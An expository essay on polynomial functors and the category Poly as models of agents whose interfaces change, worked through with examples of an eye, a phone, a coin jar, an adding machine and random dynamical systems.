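# Polynomial functors as models of agents with changing interfaces

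## What is a changing interface, and how does a polynomial describe one?

A polynomial functor is a mathematical object with the form of a polynomial from school algebra, such as $y^2 + y$. When it is used to describe a system, each term represents an output the system can show, and the term's exponent represents the inputs the system can accept while showing that output. So $y^2 + y$ describes a system with two possible outputs. The system can accept either of two inputs while showing the first output, but only one input while showing the second. These outputs and inputs make up the system's interface, which the polynomial describes without specifying the system's internal workings.

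Mathematicians and computer scientists knew about polynomial functors long before anyone applied them to agents. In *Poly* (2020), David Spivak, a mathematician at the Topos Institute, proposed them as a general setting for machines that take in signals, change state and produce output, and whose inputs, outputs and connections may change over time. Nelson Niu and Spivak developed the proposal into a textbook, *Polynomial Functors* (2023). In *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), Toby St Clere Smithe used polynomial functors to describe systems that exchange signals with their surroundings, as part of a theory of how brains predict.

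### What a fixed interface leaves out

The usual picture of an agent is a box with two arrows, one carrying actions out and the other carrying observations in. The modeler fixes the possible actions and observations at the start. The Moore machine, a standard model in the theory of computation, fits this picture exactly. *Poly* (Spivak, 2020), a set of talk slides, defines it by a set $A$ of inputs, a set $B$ of outputs, a set of states, a rule that assigns an output to each state, and a rule that takes a state and an input to the next state. $A$ and $B$ stay fixed while the machine runs. Classical active inference, a theory in which agents perceive and act to reduce the mismatch between a probabilistic model and their sensations, makes the same assumption. *Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)* (2024) describes its interface as "a fixed pair of sets".

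When a person shuts her eyes, that action changes which observations can reach her next. The box with two arrows has a place for the action and a place for the observations, but it doesn't represent how the possible observations depend on the action.

A different difficulty arises when a hand picks up a piece of chalk. Moving the hand has no effect on the chalk until the fingers close around it, and then the chalk moves with the hand. The hand can make the same movements as before, but what they act on has changed.

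A phone in airplane mode combines the two. Calls and messages can no longer arrive, and the link to the network is gone. The owner also did this on purpose, perhaps to sleep, and can undo it in the morning.

### Four kinds of change

These cases go under the one name of a changing interface, and it pays to keep them apart.

In the mildest case, the inputs a system can accept depend on its current state, and the system moves among modes that were all there from the start. The eyelid is one example. *Polynomial Life* (2022) gives another, a hedgehog that rolls into a ball to shield its soft belly from harm and other signals. The paper also counts joining a video conference as a change of shape, so the shapes can be quite abstract.

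When connections vary, each part may keep the same outputs and inputs while what feeds into what changes. *Mode dependent dynamical systems and polynomial functors* (Spivak, 2020), the notes for a talk that March, lists such cases: atoms that bond when they come near each other, things that break when someone pulls too hard, and aircraft that link up differently at different times. The 2020 paper adds a company that changes its supplier, and a person who assembles a machine and whose outputs determine how its parts connect. Spivak calls this mode dependence, a term that covers both varying inputs and varying connections when the systems' current states determine them.

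An interaction can also reshape an interface, changing the range of interfaces the system can have. A bright enough flash destroys part of a retina, and moving the eyelid cannot bring the lost signals back. *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties* (Spivak, 2026) gives the examples of a sensor damaged by its own input, an organism that gains a prosthetic limb, and a cell that gains or loses receptors as it differentiates in response to chemical signals. Earlier work in the same line let the wiring change but gave each part one fixed polynomial. The 2026 paper replaces that polynomial with a polynomial tree, an interface that may become a different polynomial after each round of output and input.

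The last kind is chosen change, where an agent makes one of these changes because it serves the agent's own ends, as the phone's owner does. Unlike the others, this kind concerns the reason for a change, which a polynomial does not represent. An eyelid may close in a reflex blink or because its owner wants to sleep, and the expression for the eyelid is the same in both cases. Any account of chosen change therefore has to add something to the description of the interface, such as a goal or a rule for comparing interfaces.

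### Positions and directions

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that an open eye can receive just two signals, light and dark. A shut eye receives only a tick, which tells it that a moment has passed and nothing more. The interface of the eye is then

$$y^2 + y.$$

The term $y^2$ stands for the open lid with its two signals. The term $y$, which is $y^1$, stands for the closed lid with its tick. The plus sign means "or", so at any moment the eye is either open or closed.

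In general a polynomial $p$ is a sum of powers of $y$,

$$p = \sum_{i \in p(1)} y^{p[i]}.$$

Each index $i$ is a position of $p$, which is one possible output or configuration of the system. The elements of the set $p[i]$ are the directions at $i$, the inputs that the system can receive while it is in that position. The set of all positions is written $p(1)$, for a reason explained below. For the eye, $p(1)$ is {open, closed}, $p[\text{open}]$ is {light, dark} and $p[\text{closed}]$ is {tick}. The exponents are sets, and the numeral 2 is shorthand for a set with two elements. The sets can be infinite. For example, a thermostat that displays a whole number and reads a real-valued temperature has the interface $\mathbb{Z}y^{\mathbb{R}}$.

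Coefficients collect like terms, as in school algebra. One of Niu and Spivak's examples is the stopwatch on a phone. At zero it offers a start button, while running it offers lap and stop, and once stopped it offers start and reset. Its polynomial is therefore $y + y^2 + y^2$, or $y + 2y^2$. This notation omits the names of the buttons by design. A wedding menu with chicken, beef and a vegetarian dish has the interface $y^3$, and so does an editing menu with cut, copy and paste. Up to relabelling, a polynomial records only how many inputs go with each output. The modeller has to add what the inputs mean, how likely they are and whether the agent would welcome them.

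A monomial is a polynomial whose positions all have the same directions, so it can be written as a single term $By^A$. This is the old box with two arrows, with outputs from $B$ and inputs from $A$ whatever the state, so a fixed interface is a special case of a polynomial. Niu and Spivak model a person picking up chalk, using both kinds of interface. The person's hand is up or down, and its fingers press or do not press, which makes four positions. In each position the hand senses whether the chalk is up or down, so the person has the fixed interface $4y^2$. The chalk is also up or down, and is either in the hand or out of it. It always receives the presence or absence of pressure, and when it is in the hand it also receives the hand's height, so it has the changing interface $2y^2 + 2y^4$.

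The shut eye needs a tick, even though the tick carries no information, because a system moves to its next state only when it receives a direction. If the shut eye took no input, its term would be $y^0 = 1$, and an eye with the interface $y^2 + 1$ could shut once and never open again. Niu and Spivak call a position with no directions a "dead end" and use one in a machine that reads symbols until it reaches an accepting state and then halts.

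The distinction is easy to miss, even in the book. One of its first examples is a coin jar whose slot takes a penny, a nickel, a dime or a quarter when open and nothing when closed, which the book writes as $y^4 + 1$. This polynomial correctly describes what the jar accepts at a given moment, but as the interface of a jar that persists over time, it would mean that nobody could reopen the slot once it closed. Spivak keeps the distinction in the March 2020 notes, where an adding machine has a ready mode that takes two numbers, a busy mode and a mode that displays the result. The comment beside the busy mode reads "take no input", but the interface has $y$ there instead of 1, so the machine can keep working.

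### Why it is a functor, and why outputs decide inputs

In category theory, which studies objects through the maps between them, a functor on sets is a rule that turns every set into another set, and every function between sets into a function between the results, in a way that respects doing one function after another. A polynomial is such a rule because one can substitute a set for $y$. For the eye, a set $X$ becomes $X^2 + X$. An element of this new set consists of a position together with a choice of one element of $X$ for each direction at that position. If $X$ has three elements, there are $9 + 3 = 12$ of these. If $X$ has only one element, there is only one way to make the choices at each position, so there are $1 + 1 = 2$, one for each position. This is why $p(1)$ denotes the set of positions. Substitution also lets a polynomial interface run. When $X$ is a set of states, an element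 of $p(X)$ is an output together with a next state for every input allowed at that output.

Under this definition, the hidden state affects which inputs are available only through the position, which is what the system shows. Niu and Spivak concede that this may seem limiting, but argue that a position should capture everything an outside observer could perceive about the system. An observer could find out if the available inputs changed, so any such change must also change the position.

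This is a coherent rule for building models, but it needs care as a claim about agents. For example, a caller can't tell that a phone in a bag is in airplane mode until the call fails. The defence still works, because the failed call reveals the difference, but it stretches the word "shows". A position then means whatever distinguishes one set of acceptable inputs from another, even if nobody could see it at a glance. An agent that secretly stops listening also gets no separate description at this level. Either the modeller gives it another position, so the change is not secret, or the agent still accepts the inputs and ignores them.

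### Maps between interfaces

Interfaces become useful once there is a way to connect one to another. Suppose an engineer has a sensor socket with two positions, live and off. When live, it accepts the signals bright and dim; when off, it accepts nothing, and the device stops. Its polynomial is $y^2 + 1$. To plug the eye, $y^2 + y$, into the socket, the engineer has to decide which position the socket shows for each position of the eye, and which signal the eye then receives for each signal that arrives at the socket.

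A map of polynomials from $p$ to $q$ answers these questions. It sends each position $i$ of $p$ forward to a position $j$ of $q$ and, for each $i$, sends every direction at $j$ backward to a direction at $i$. The two parts run in opposite directions because the inner system's outputs travel outward and its inputs travel inward. The backward part may depend on $i$, since the inner system can accept only the inputs its current position allows. Niu and Spivak call such a map a dependent lens. Between monomials, it reduces to two ordinary functions, which functional programmers know as "get" and "put".

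The backward part of the rule also follows from the definition of a functor, without reference to signals. An element of $p(X)$ is a position $i$ with a label from $X$ on each of its directions. Turning it into an element of $q(X)$ requires choosing a position $j$ of $q$ and labeling each direction there. If the method must work the same way for every set $X$, the only labels available are those already on the directions at $i$. Each direction at $j$ must therefore be assigned a direction at $i$ and given its label. Niu and Spivak prove that these uniform methods, called natural transformations from $p$ to $q$, correspond one to one with the forward-and-backward rules.

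For small interfaces one can count the maps by hand. These are the options for the eye and the socket:

| Position of the eye | Ways to send it to "live" | Ways to send it to "off" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (light, dark) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Closed (tick) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the open eye goes to "live", then bright and dim must each go back to light or dark, which can happen in $2^2 = 4$ ways. If it goes to "off", there are no directions to send back, which counts as one way, so the open eye has 5 choices. The closed eye has 2 choices. It can go to "live", with bright and dim both going back to the tick, or it can go to "off". The choice for one position does not restrict the choice for the other, so there are $5 \times 2 = 10$ maps in all. We can get the same count by substituting the number of directions at each position of the eye into $y^2 + 1$, which gives 5 for the open eye and 2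 for the closed eye, and multiplying the results.

One of the ten maps sends both open and closed to "live". When the lid is open, bright arrives as light and dim as dark. When the lid is shut, both arrive as the tick. From outside, the socket always appears live and signals keep coming, but during a blink the eye registers only that time has passed. Another map agrees with this one on the open eye but sends the closed eye to "off". Under that map, the eye never reopens after its first blink, because "off" has no directions.

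There are no maps from $y^2 + 1$ to $y^2 + y$. Such a map would have to send the position "off" to "open" or "closed", and then send each direction there back to a direction at "off". Both "open" and "closed" have at least one direction, but "off" has none. A stopped device therefore cannot stand in for one that still accepts input. Evaluating at 0 confirms this, because $y^2 + 1$ is 1 there and $y^2 + y$ is 0, and there is no function from a one-element set to the empty set.

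Niu and Spivak's first example includes a person, the owner of a coin jar. The owner is needy, greedy or content, and each mood comes with its own options. A needy or greedy owner keeps the jar open, and a content one keeps it closed. The needy owner spends on receiving a penny and saves on receiving any larger coin. The greedy owner asks for more on receiving a penny or a nickel and accepts a dime or a quarter. These rules define a single map from $y^3 + 2y^2$ to $y^4 + 1$, out of $82 \times 17 \times 17 = 23{,}698$ possible ones, so even in this toy example the two interfaces leave much about how the parties will interact undecided.

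A map from $p$ to $q$ can be composed with a map from $q$ to $r$. Positions go forward through both maps, and directions come back through both in reverse order. Each polynomial also has an identity map, which changes nothing. A category consists of objects, arrows between them, a way to compose the arrows, and an identity arrow for each object. In the category **Poly**, the objects are polynomials and the arrows are these maps.

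### Sum and tensor

*A summary of categorical structures in Poly* (Spivak, 2024) lists ten monoidal structures on **Poly**. A monoidal structure is, roughly, a well-behaved way of combining two polynomials into a third. To describe agents, we first need two of these structures, sum and tensor.

Let the phone have two positions. On the network it can receive a call, a message or nothing new, and in airplane mode it receives only a tick. Its interface is $y^3 + y$. The sum of the eye and the phone is

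$$(y^2 + y) + (y^3 + y) = y^3 + y^2 + 2y.$$

The sum of the eye and the phone has four positions, each with its original directions. At any moment, a system with this interface is either in one of the eye's positions or in one of the phone's. Adding an eye to a phone gives a strange object, but addition is natural when the parts are modes of one thing. For example, the eye is the sum of an eye that is always open, $y^2$, and an eye that is always shut, $y$.

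The tensor, with the symbol $\otimes$, puts two interfaces side by side. A position of the tensor is a pair of positions, one from each side, and a direction is a pair of directions. Numbers of positions multiply, and so do exponents:

$$(y^2 + y) \otimes (y^3 + y) = y^6 + y^3 + y^2 + y.$$

With the eye open and the phone on the network, there are $2 \times 3 = 6$ possible joint inputs. With the eye shut and the phone on the network there are three, and with the eye open and the phone in airplane mode there are two. The last term, $y$, represents the eye shut and the phone in airplane mode, when the only joint input is the double tick.

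This is not the multiplication of school algebra, which adds exponents. **Poly** has that operation too, and it means something else. In the ordinary product each step brings an input to one side or the other, whereas in the tensor each step brings an input to both. The tensor is therefore the right operation for two agents that live through the same moments. It is also strict about time, as a calculation in Spivak's 2020 paper brings out:

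$$(y^3 + y) \otimes (y^2 + 1) = y^6 + y^2 + 2.$$

The left factor represents the phone and the right factor represents the engineer's socket. The 2 at the end is the number of joint positions in which the socket is off, and neither position has any directions. So when the socket stops, the phone stops too, even though nothing connects them. To let one part fail while the rest carries on, a modeller has to give the failed part a tick.

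The tensor places systems side by side, which Niu and Spivak compare to putting two systems in the same room. A map out of the tensor makes them interact by determining what each system receives, based on the positions of all of them. Polynomials can express varying connections because this map may treat each combination of positions differently, connecting two systems in some positions but not in others.

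### Which half is the action?

Papers differ on what positions and directions stand for, so a reader moving between them can easily reverse the arrows. In Spivak's 2026 paper, positions are a system's outputs, and the directions at a position are the inputs it can receive there. *Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)* uses the same reading. *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors* (2022) calls positions "configurations", a slightly broader term that suits a posture better than "output" does. *Polynomial Life* calls the polynomial a phenotype, its set of positions the morphology, and all its directions together the sensorium. In all these readings, an agent's actions are represented by positions and its observations by directions.

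*Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* (2026) uses the opposite convention. A polynomial is the interface of a function in a program, where the positions are the arguments the function takes and the directions at an argument are the results it may return. A map from one interface to another is a program that implements the first function by calling the second. It translates the argument forward, makes the call, and translates the result back.

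The two readings do not conflict, because the formula fixes only the order of events, in which something comes first and the range of possible replies depends on it. In a function call, the caller's argument comes first. In chess, another example from Spivak's 2026 paper, a player's move comes first and the opponent's legal responses are the directions. Which half counts as action depends on whose interface the polynomial describes. If an agent sees a situation and then picks from the moves available there, a polynomial with the situations as positions and the moves as directions describes the interface of the agent's environment.

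Even within Niu and Spivak's book, the description of directions shifts. The early chapters describe them as options on a menu, and the coin jar's owner has the directions "save" and "spend", which sound much more like actions than perceptions. In a later example, a robot moves on a seven-by-seven grid. Its positions are the 49 squares, and its directions are the moves that someone can tell it to make, four in a corner and nine in the middle. A student of reinforcement learning would call those moves the robot's actions, but in the example they are commands from outside.

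The computer science literature on containers calls Niu and Spivak's positions "shapes" and their directions "positions."

### Where the idea comes from

Containers are one source of the approach. A container describes a data type by its possible shapes and, for each shape, the places that hold data. A list's shape is its length, and a list of length $n$ has $n$ places, so the polynomial for lists is $1 + y + y^2 + y^3 + \cdots$. Spivak's July 2020 slides identify **Poly** with the category of containers in the sense of the computer scientist Michael Abbott, and Niu and Spivak credit the notion of a polynomial functor, with some caution, to the mathematician André Joyal. Spivak came to polynomial functors from wiring diagrams. Work that appeared between 2015 and 2017 had already let collections of machines rewire themselves according to their joint state, but the 2020 paper calls the earlier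 presentation "fairly ad hoc" and recasts it in **Poly**, where the sums, tensors and maps already exist. The textbook began the same year as a joint project with David Jaz Myers on categories and dynamical systems, which soon split into two books. By 2022, according to Niu and Spivak, twelve of the fifty-nine presentations at the main applied category theory conference referred to **Poly** or a close relative. Cambridge University Press published the finished book, Niu and Spivak (2025), at 488 pages in October 2025.

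## How does a system run on a polynomial interface?

An interface lists what can pass in and out at a given moment, but a running system also has to carry something from one moment to the next. A Moore machine, with its fixed set $A$ of inputs and fixed set $B$ of outputs, does this with a set $S$ of states, and its two rules are the functions

$$\text{return}\colon S \to B, \qquad \text{update}\colon S \times A \to S.$$

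Niu and Spivak trace a machine with three states, left, right and bottom, which returns 0 at left and 1 at the other two. If it starts at bottom and receives red, red, blue, red, it moves to left, left, right and left, and its outputs are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. Four inputs give five outputs because the machine returns its first output before it receives any input.

### From fixed inputs to a polynomial

On a general interface $p$, the directions vary with the position, so the update function can't take its inputs from a single set $A$. A system on $p$ consists of a set $S$ of states, a position $\text{return}(s)$ for each state $s$, and a next state $\text{update}(s,d)$ for each direction $d$ at $\text{return}(s)$.

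For example, the eye with interface $y^2 + y$ can have two states, rested and dazzled. A rested eye is open; dark leaves it rested and light dazzles it. A dazzled eye is closed, and the tick makes it rested again, so the eye blinks after every flash.

There are two ways to package this information. Recall that an element of $p(S)$ is a position together with a state for each direction there. The rules for the eye assign one such element to each state:

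- rested goes to (open; light ↦ dazzled, dark ↦ rested)
- dazzled goes to (closed; tick ↦ rested)

So a system on $p$ is a function $S \to p(S)$, which computer scientists call a coalgebra for $p$.

The system is also a map of polynomials $Sy^S \to p$. The monomial $Sy^S$ has one position for each state and, at every position, one direction for each state. The map consists of two functions. The return function sends each state $s$ forward to a position of $p$, and the update function sends each direction at that position back to a direction at $s$, which is again a state. States serve as positions to represent where the system is and as directions to represent where it goes next. Spivak (2026), in *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, proves that the two descriptions agree by unpacking both into this pair of functions. For example, if $p = y^2 + y$ and there are two states,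 $p(S)$ has $2^2 + 2 = 6$ elements, so there are $6^2 = 36$ functions from $S$ to $p(S)$. There are also 36 maps from $2y^2$ to $y^2 + y$, since each of the two positions allows six choices.

The coalgebra is convenient for running a system, and the map of polynomials for connecting it to something else. Composing $Sy^S \to p$ with a map $p \to q$ gives a system on $q$ with the same states. For instance, the earlier map always shows the engineer's socket as "live". Composing the blinking eye with this map gives a device that always appears live but still blinks inside.

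Niu and Spivak point out a weakness in the second description, which is that nothing in the polynomial $Sy^S$ itself ties a state as a position to the same state as a direction. The polynomials $\{4,6\}y^{\{4,6\}}$ and $\{3,5\}y^{\{6,7\}}$ are isomorphic, but only the first has matching labels, which are needed to identify a machine's state after a step. The problem also affects comparisons between systems. Spivak (2021), in *Learners' Languages*, warns that a map of polynomials from $Sy^S$ to $Ty^T$ is the wrong way to compare a system with states $S$ to one with states $T$. The right way is a function $f\colon S \to T$ that preserves outputs and commutes with updates, so that taking a step and then applying $f$ gives the same state as applying $f$ and then taking the step.

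### Adding 2 and 3

The adding machine in Spivak's March 2020 notes shows a changing interface at work. Adding takes time, and while the machine is busy it should not accept new numbers. Its interface is

$$y^{\mathbb{N}\times\mathbb{N}} + y + \mathbb{N}y.$$

The first term is the ready position, which accepts any pair of natural numbers. The second is the busy position, which accepts only a tick. The third represents infinitely many positions, one for each answer the machine might display, and each also accepts only a tick.

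The machine's states are "Ready" and "Work $m$ $n$" for every pair of natural numbers, so the state set is $\mathbb{N}\times\mathbb{N} + 1$. From Ready, the pair $(m,n)$ leads to Work $m$ $n$. While $m$ is above zero, the machine shows "busy", and each tick takes one from $m$ and adds one to $n$. When $m$ reaches zero the machine displays $n$, and the next tick returns it to Ready. The sum $2 + 3$ runs as follows:

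| State | Position shown | Input allowed | Input received | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | ready | any pair of natural numbers | (2, 3) | Work 2 3 |
| Work 2 3 | busy | tick only | tick | Work 1 4 |
| Work 1 4 | busy | tick only | tick | Work 0 5 |
| Work 0 5 | output 5 | tick only | tick | Ready |

After four inputs the machine can take a new pair. In general a round takes $m + 2$ inputs, so $3 + 2$ takes five, although the answer is the same. An observer who counts the busy steps can work out both numbers only once the answer appears. The count is the first number, and the answer minus the count is the second.

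The rules cover exactly the cases that can arise. They don't include one for entering $(7, 1)$ halfway through a sum, because the busy position has no such direction. A Moore machine with one fixed input set would need a rule for that input.

### Behaviour trees

When the adding machine shows "busy", its state might be Work 1 4 or Work 1 7, and the two look the same from outside. One tick later, the first displays 5 and the second displays 8. To describe a state from outside, we therefore need its present output and all its possible futures.

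A behaviour tree records a system's outputs for every sequence of allowed inputs. Niu and Spivak define a tree on $p$ as a rooted tree in which every node carries a position of $p$ and has exactly one branch for each direction at that position. When a state $s$ unfolds into such a tree, the root carries $\text{return}(s)$. For each direction $d$ there, a branch leads to a new node that carries the output of $\text{update}(s,d)$. The same rule applies at each new node, and a branch ends only if it reaches a position with no directions. Every state unfolds into exactly one tree because the system has one output for each state and one next state for each allowed input.

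The first two levels of the tree already appear in the algebra. Substituting the eye's polynomial into itself gives

$$(y^2 + y)^2 + (y^2 + y) = y^4 + 2y^3 + 2y^2 + y.$$

The coefficients add up to six, the number of ways an eye can behave over two moments. Each exponent counts the possible sequences of two inputs for one of those behaviors. The rested eye corresponds to one of the $y^3$ terms because it can receive light and then a tick, dark and then light, or dark twice. Repeated substitution gives trees with three levels, then four, and the full tree extends all of these finite trees.

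How many trees there are depends heavily on the interface:

- On $y + 1$, a tree is fixed by the number of ticks before the system stops, which may be zero, any other natural number or infinity.
- On $y^A$ with a nonempty set $A$, there is only one tree. The system accepts inputs but always shows the same thing.
- On $2y$, a tree is an endless sequence of two possible outputs. There are uncountably many of these, so, as Niu and Spivak remark, most of them have no description in a finite language.

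The trees on $p$ form a system on $p$. Its states are the trees, its output is the position at the root, and an input $d$ moves it along the matching branch to the subtree there. Any other system on $p$ has exactly one structure-preserving function into this one, which sends each state $s$ to its behaviour tree. The function is unique because it must preserve outputs, which fixes the root. It must also respect updates, so the subtree along $d$ has to be the tree of $\text{update}(s,d)$, which fixes the next level. The same argument fixes each level below. Because of this property, the system of trees is called the terminal coalgebra.

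Two states with the same tree can't be told apart from outside. For example, we can give the blinking eye a hidden counter that records whether the number of flashes so far is odd or even. The new eye has four states, but the counter never affects the lid. The function that forgets the counter preserves outputs and updates, so each state of the new eye has the same tree as its counterpart in the old one. No sequence of signals could reveal the counter, even if each signal were chosen in response to what the eye had done so far. *Dynamic Tracing* (2023) builds on this idea by treating machines with equal behaviour as the same. It starts from the Mealy machine, whose output may depend on its current input as well as its state. Such a machine also fits a polynomial, $B^Ay^A$, where each position is a rule that assigns an output in $B$ to every input in $A$.

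Whether two states look alike depends on the interface. At the eye's own interface, rested and dazzled differ immediately, because the eye is open when rested and shut when dazzled. Through the always-live socket, both states have the same tree, with "live" at every node, so an engineer on the other side can't tell when the eye blinks. "From outside" means only through the interface the modeller chose. An engineer who took the eye apart or measured its energy use might find the counter, but would be using a different interface.

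Trees can also express requirements on a system. In *Learners' Languages*, Spivak defines a proposition about systems on $p$ as a set of trees that contains every subtree of its members. "Whenever light arrives, the eye shuts next" is a proposition, because if it holds now it holds after every later step, but "the eye is open" is not, because the next input may shut the eye. Propositions constrain behaviour without mentioning the state set, so the eye with the counter satisfies exactly the same propositions as the eye without it.

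### Closing a system off

Each of these systems waits for something else to supply its inputs. The simplest environment is a rule $\gamma$ that answers every position of $p$ with one of the directions at that position. In **Poly** this is a map from $p$ to $y$. Since $y$ has just one position, the forward half of the map involves no choice, and the backward half picks a direction at each position of $p$. Mathematicians call it a section. Composing the system with this map leaves a single function from states to states, which Niu and Spivak write as

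$$\gamma'(s) = \text{update}(s, \gamma(\text{return}(s))).$$

The state produces an output, the environment returns an input that depends on that output, and the input determines the next state. The system and its environment together form a closed dynamical system, which is a set of states with a function $\gamma'$ from that set to itself. Starting from $s_0$, it passes through the states $s_0, \gamma'(s_0), \gamma'(\gamma'(s_0))$ and so on, and an outside observer can tell only that time is passing.

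The eye has $2 \times 1 = 2$ sections, because the environment can send an open eye light or dark but can send a shut eye only a tick. Under constant light the eye alternates between rested and dazzled forever, and in constant darkness a rested eye stays rested. A section for the adding machine is a choice of one pair of numbers. If the pair is $(2,3)$, the machine cycles through the four states in the table forever. If it starts at Work 9 9, it first finishes that sum, displays 18 and then enters the same cycle.

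Spivak (2020) notes that the sections of $p$ form the product of its sets of directions, so an interface has no sections if even one position has no directions. For example, the socket $y^2 + 1$ has $2 \times 0 = 0$ sections, because an environment has no direction to send to the device once it has stopped.

An environment of this kind has no memory. It always gives the same answer to the same position, so it can't set the adding machine $2 + 3$ first and $4 + 1$ afterwards. A teacher who sets a different sum each time needs states of her own, which makes her a second system. The modeller can then place the two systems side by side with the tensor and close off the pair, which gives a closed dynamical system whose states each pair a machine state with a teacher state.

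### Chance and continuous time

A system's updates can also be random. Suppose the dazzled eye reopens with probability one half when a tick reaches it, and otherwise stays shut. The update function must then return a probability distribution over states. If $\mathcal{P}S$ denotes the set of distributions on $S$, the system becomes a function $S \to p(\mathcal{P}S)$. St Clere Smithe's 2022 thesis places this in a general pattern of functions $X \to FX$. When $F$ leaves each set unchanged, these functions are closed deterministic systems. When $F$ takes a set to its set of distributions, they are Markov chains, in which the next state is random and its probabilities depend only on the current state.

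*Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors* extends this to time that need not come in steps. Time can be any set $\mathbb{T}$ of durations with an addition and a zero, such as the natural numbers or the real numbers. An open Markov process on $p$ then has an output map and an update map:

$$\vartheta^o\colon \mathbb{T} \times S \to p(1), \qquad \vartheta^u\colon \sum_{t \in \mathbb{T}} \sum_{s \in S} p[\vartheta^o(t,s)] \to \mathcal{P}S.$$

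The output map picks a position for each duration and state. The update map takes a duration, a state and a direction allowed at that position, and returns a distribution over new states.

These two maps need a further condition, because otherwise what happens over two seconds might have nothing to do with what happens over one second and then another. The paper imposes it through closure: for every section $\gamma$, the closed system that results must be a Markov process. Zero time must change nothing, and the odds over a long stretch must follow from the odds over its parts. With finitely many states, this means

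$$\vartheta^\gamma_{t+u}(z \mid x) = \sum_{w \in S} \vartheta^\gamma_u(z \mid w)\, \vartheta^\gamma_t(w \mid x).$$

To get from $x$ to $z$ in two steps, the system must pass through some state $w$, and the formula adds up the probabilities over every such $w$. Under constant light, the random eye goes from dazzled to rested in two steps with probability $\frac12 \times 0 + \frac12 \times \frac12 = \frac14$. It has to stay shut on the first step and reopen on the second, because if it reopened on the first, the light would dazzle it again. In the long run it is open a third of the time.

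*Some Notions of (Open) Dynamical System on Polynomial Interfaces*, an earlier draft by St. Clere Smithe (2021), gives the deterministic version of the definition. This version requires every closure to be an ordinary closed dynamical system, and a system on the trivial interface $y$ is exactly such a closed system. In discrete time, a single step determines all the rest, so the definition reduces to functions $S \to p(S)$.

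Continuous time needs more care than the examples in these papers suggest. The examples take a differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x,a)$ with output $b = g(x)$, and the update map returns its solution for each starting point and input. Suppose the equation is $\dot{x} = a$, the output is $x$, and the environment returns each output as the input. If the input is held fixed for time $t$, the state goes from $x$ to $(1+t)x$. One stretch of length 2 then gives $3x$, but two stretches of length 1 give $4x$, so this closure breaks the condition that the two results agree. If the input instead changes continuously with the state, the equation becomes $\dot{x} = x$, whose solution $e^t x$ satisfies the condition. The same problem would arise in discrete time if one input had to cover two steps, but it can be avoided by specifying only a single step and repeating it. For continuous systems, the differential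 equation is therefore a safer description than a table of solutions with the input held fixed.

In an open Markov process, only the transition to the next state is random. The duration and the current state determine the position, which determines the set of inputs the system can accept. If an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to shut its eyes, the toss is part of the transition, and the new state then determines whether its eyes are open.

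Randomness can also enter from outside the system. St. Clere Smithe's draft defines random dynamical systems, in which a separate source of noise drives a deterministic system. In *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, Spivak similarly describes a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent making decisions when it sees only part of a changing situation. Each round has five stages: the system shows an observation, receives an action, shows a probability distribution, receives an outcome drawn from it, and shows a reward. The distribution is a position and the outcome is a direction, so the random draw happens outside the system and the model remains an ordinary function from states into a polynomial. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) instead starts from one general definition of a system and varies only how a step may turn out.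 This gives deterministic machines, machines with several possible next states, and partially observable decision processes. The paper's interfaces are fixed pairs of inputs and outputs, however, so the inputs cannot depend on position.

### When the maps are random too

So far the connections have been exact, and any randomness has been inside the system or in its surroundings. But a real cable sometimes turns a bright signal into a dark one. *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors* models this with a category that has the same polynomials as **Poly** but allows noise in the maps. The forward half of a map still sends each position to a definite position, but the backward half may send a direction to a probability distribution over directions. For example, "bright" at the socket might reach the open eye as light nine times in ten and as dark otherwise.

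The paper sketches a proof that, for a single system, repeating the deterministic construction in this category gives exactly the open Markov processes. The tensor also carries over, with each side drawing its signals independently.

The difficulty comes when several systems share a source of noise. In **Poly**, the ways of wiring two systems into an outer interface $r$ correspond one-to-one to maps from the first system's interface to the internal hom, a polynomial whose positions are the ways of wiring the second system into $r$. With random maps, this correspondence holds only when the signals to the two systems are uncorrelated. Suppose a flickering lamp shines on two open eyes, and at each moment both receive light or both receive dark, with equal odds. Independent draws with the same odds for each eye would instead give the eyes different signals half the time.

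A modeller can avoid this by making the lamp a third system. Its state changes at random, its output is bright or dark, and an exact map sends that output to both eyes. The random change then happens once, inside the lamp, so both eyes always receive the same output.

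## Could a fixed interface with unused inputs do the same job?

Instead of making inputs depend on position, a modeller could give every position the same large set of inputs and build the machine to ignore any input that makes no sense at the time. The interface is then a monomial, and an ordinary Moore machine can run on it. Programs for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, often work this way. They keep one fixed list of actions for every situation, together with a mask, which is a table of yes and no entries marking the actions the agent may use.

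The sceptic is right about a good deal, and the eyelid is small enough to show how much.

### Padding the eyelid

We can pad the eye's interface from $y^2 + y$ to $2y^2$ by letting the shut eye receive light and dark instead of a tick. The blinking eye is easy to adapt to this interface, since light and dark can both do what the tick did when the eye is dazzled.

With a fixed interface, the shut eye has to ignore light and dark by treating both as the passing of a moment. If it ignored them by staying in the same state, it would never reopen, since it has no other inputs. Niu and Spivak set an exercise on this second kind of ignoring, in which every position gains an extra input that leaves the state unchanged. This suits a system that changes only when something happens to it.

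With two internal states, there are 36 machines on $y^2 + y$. On $2y^2$, each state has one of two positions and a next state for each of two inputs, which makes $2 \times 2^2 = 8$ choices per state and $8^2 = 64$ machines. In 36 of these, every shut state has the same next state for light and dark, and these machines match the ones on $y^2 + y$ one for one. In the other 28, the next state of at least one shut state depends on whether the input is light or dark, so the eye reacts to light while shut.

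The proportion of sensible machines falls quickly as states are added. With $n$ states it is

$$\left(\frac{n^2 + n}{2n^2}\right)^n = \left(\frac{n+1}{2n}\right)^n,$$

which for ten states is about one in 400.

Maps of polynomials give an exact comparison between the changing interface $y^2 + y$ and the fixed interface $2y^2$. One map from $y^2 + y$ to $2y^2$ sends open to open and closed to closed. It keeps the open eye's signals the same and sends both of the closed eye's signals back to the tick. A map in the other direction also keeps the positions and the open eye's signals, and sends the tick back to dark. Going from $y^2 + y$ to $2y^2$ and back changes nothing, because the tick is sent to dark and then back to the tick. A modeller can therefore pad any machine on $y^2 + y$ with unused inputs and later recover it unchanged.

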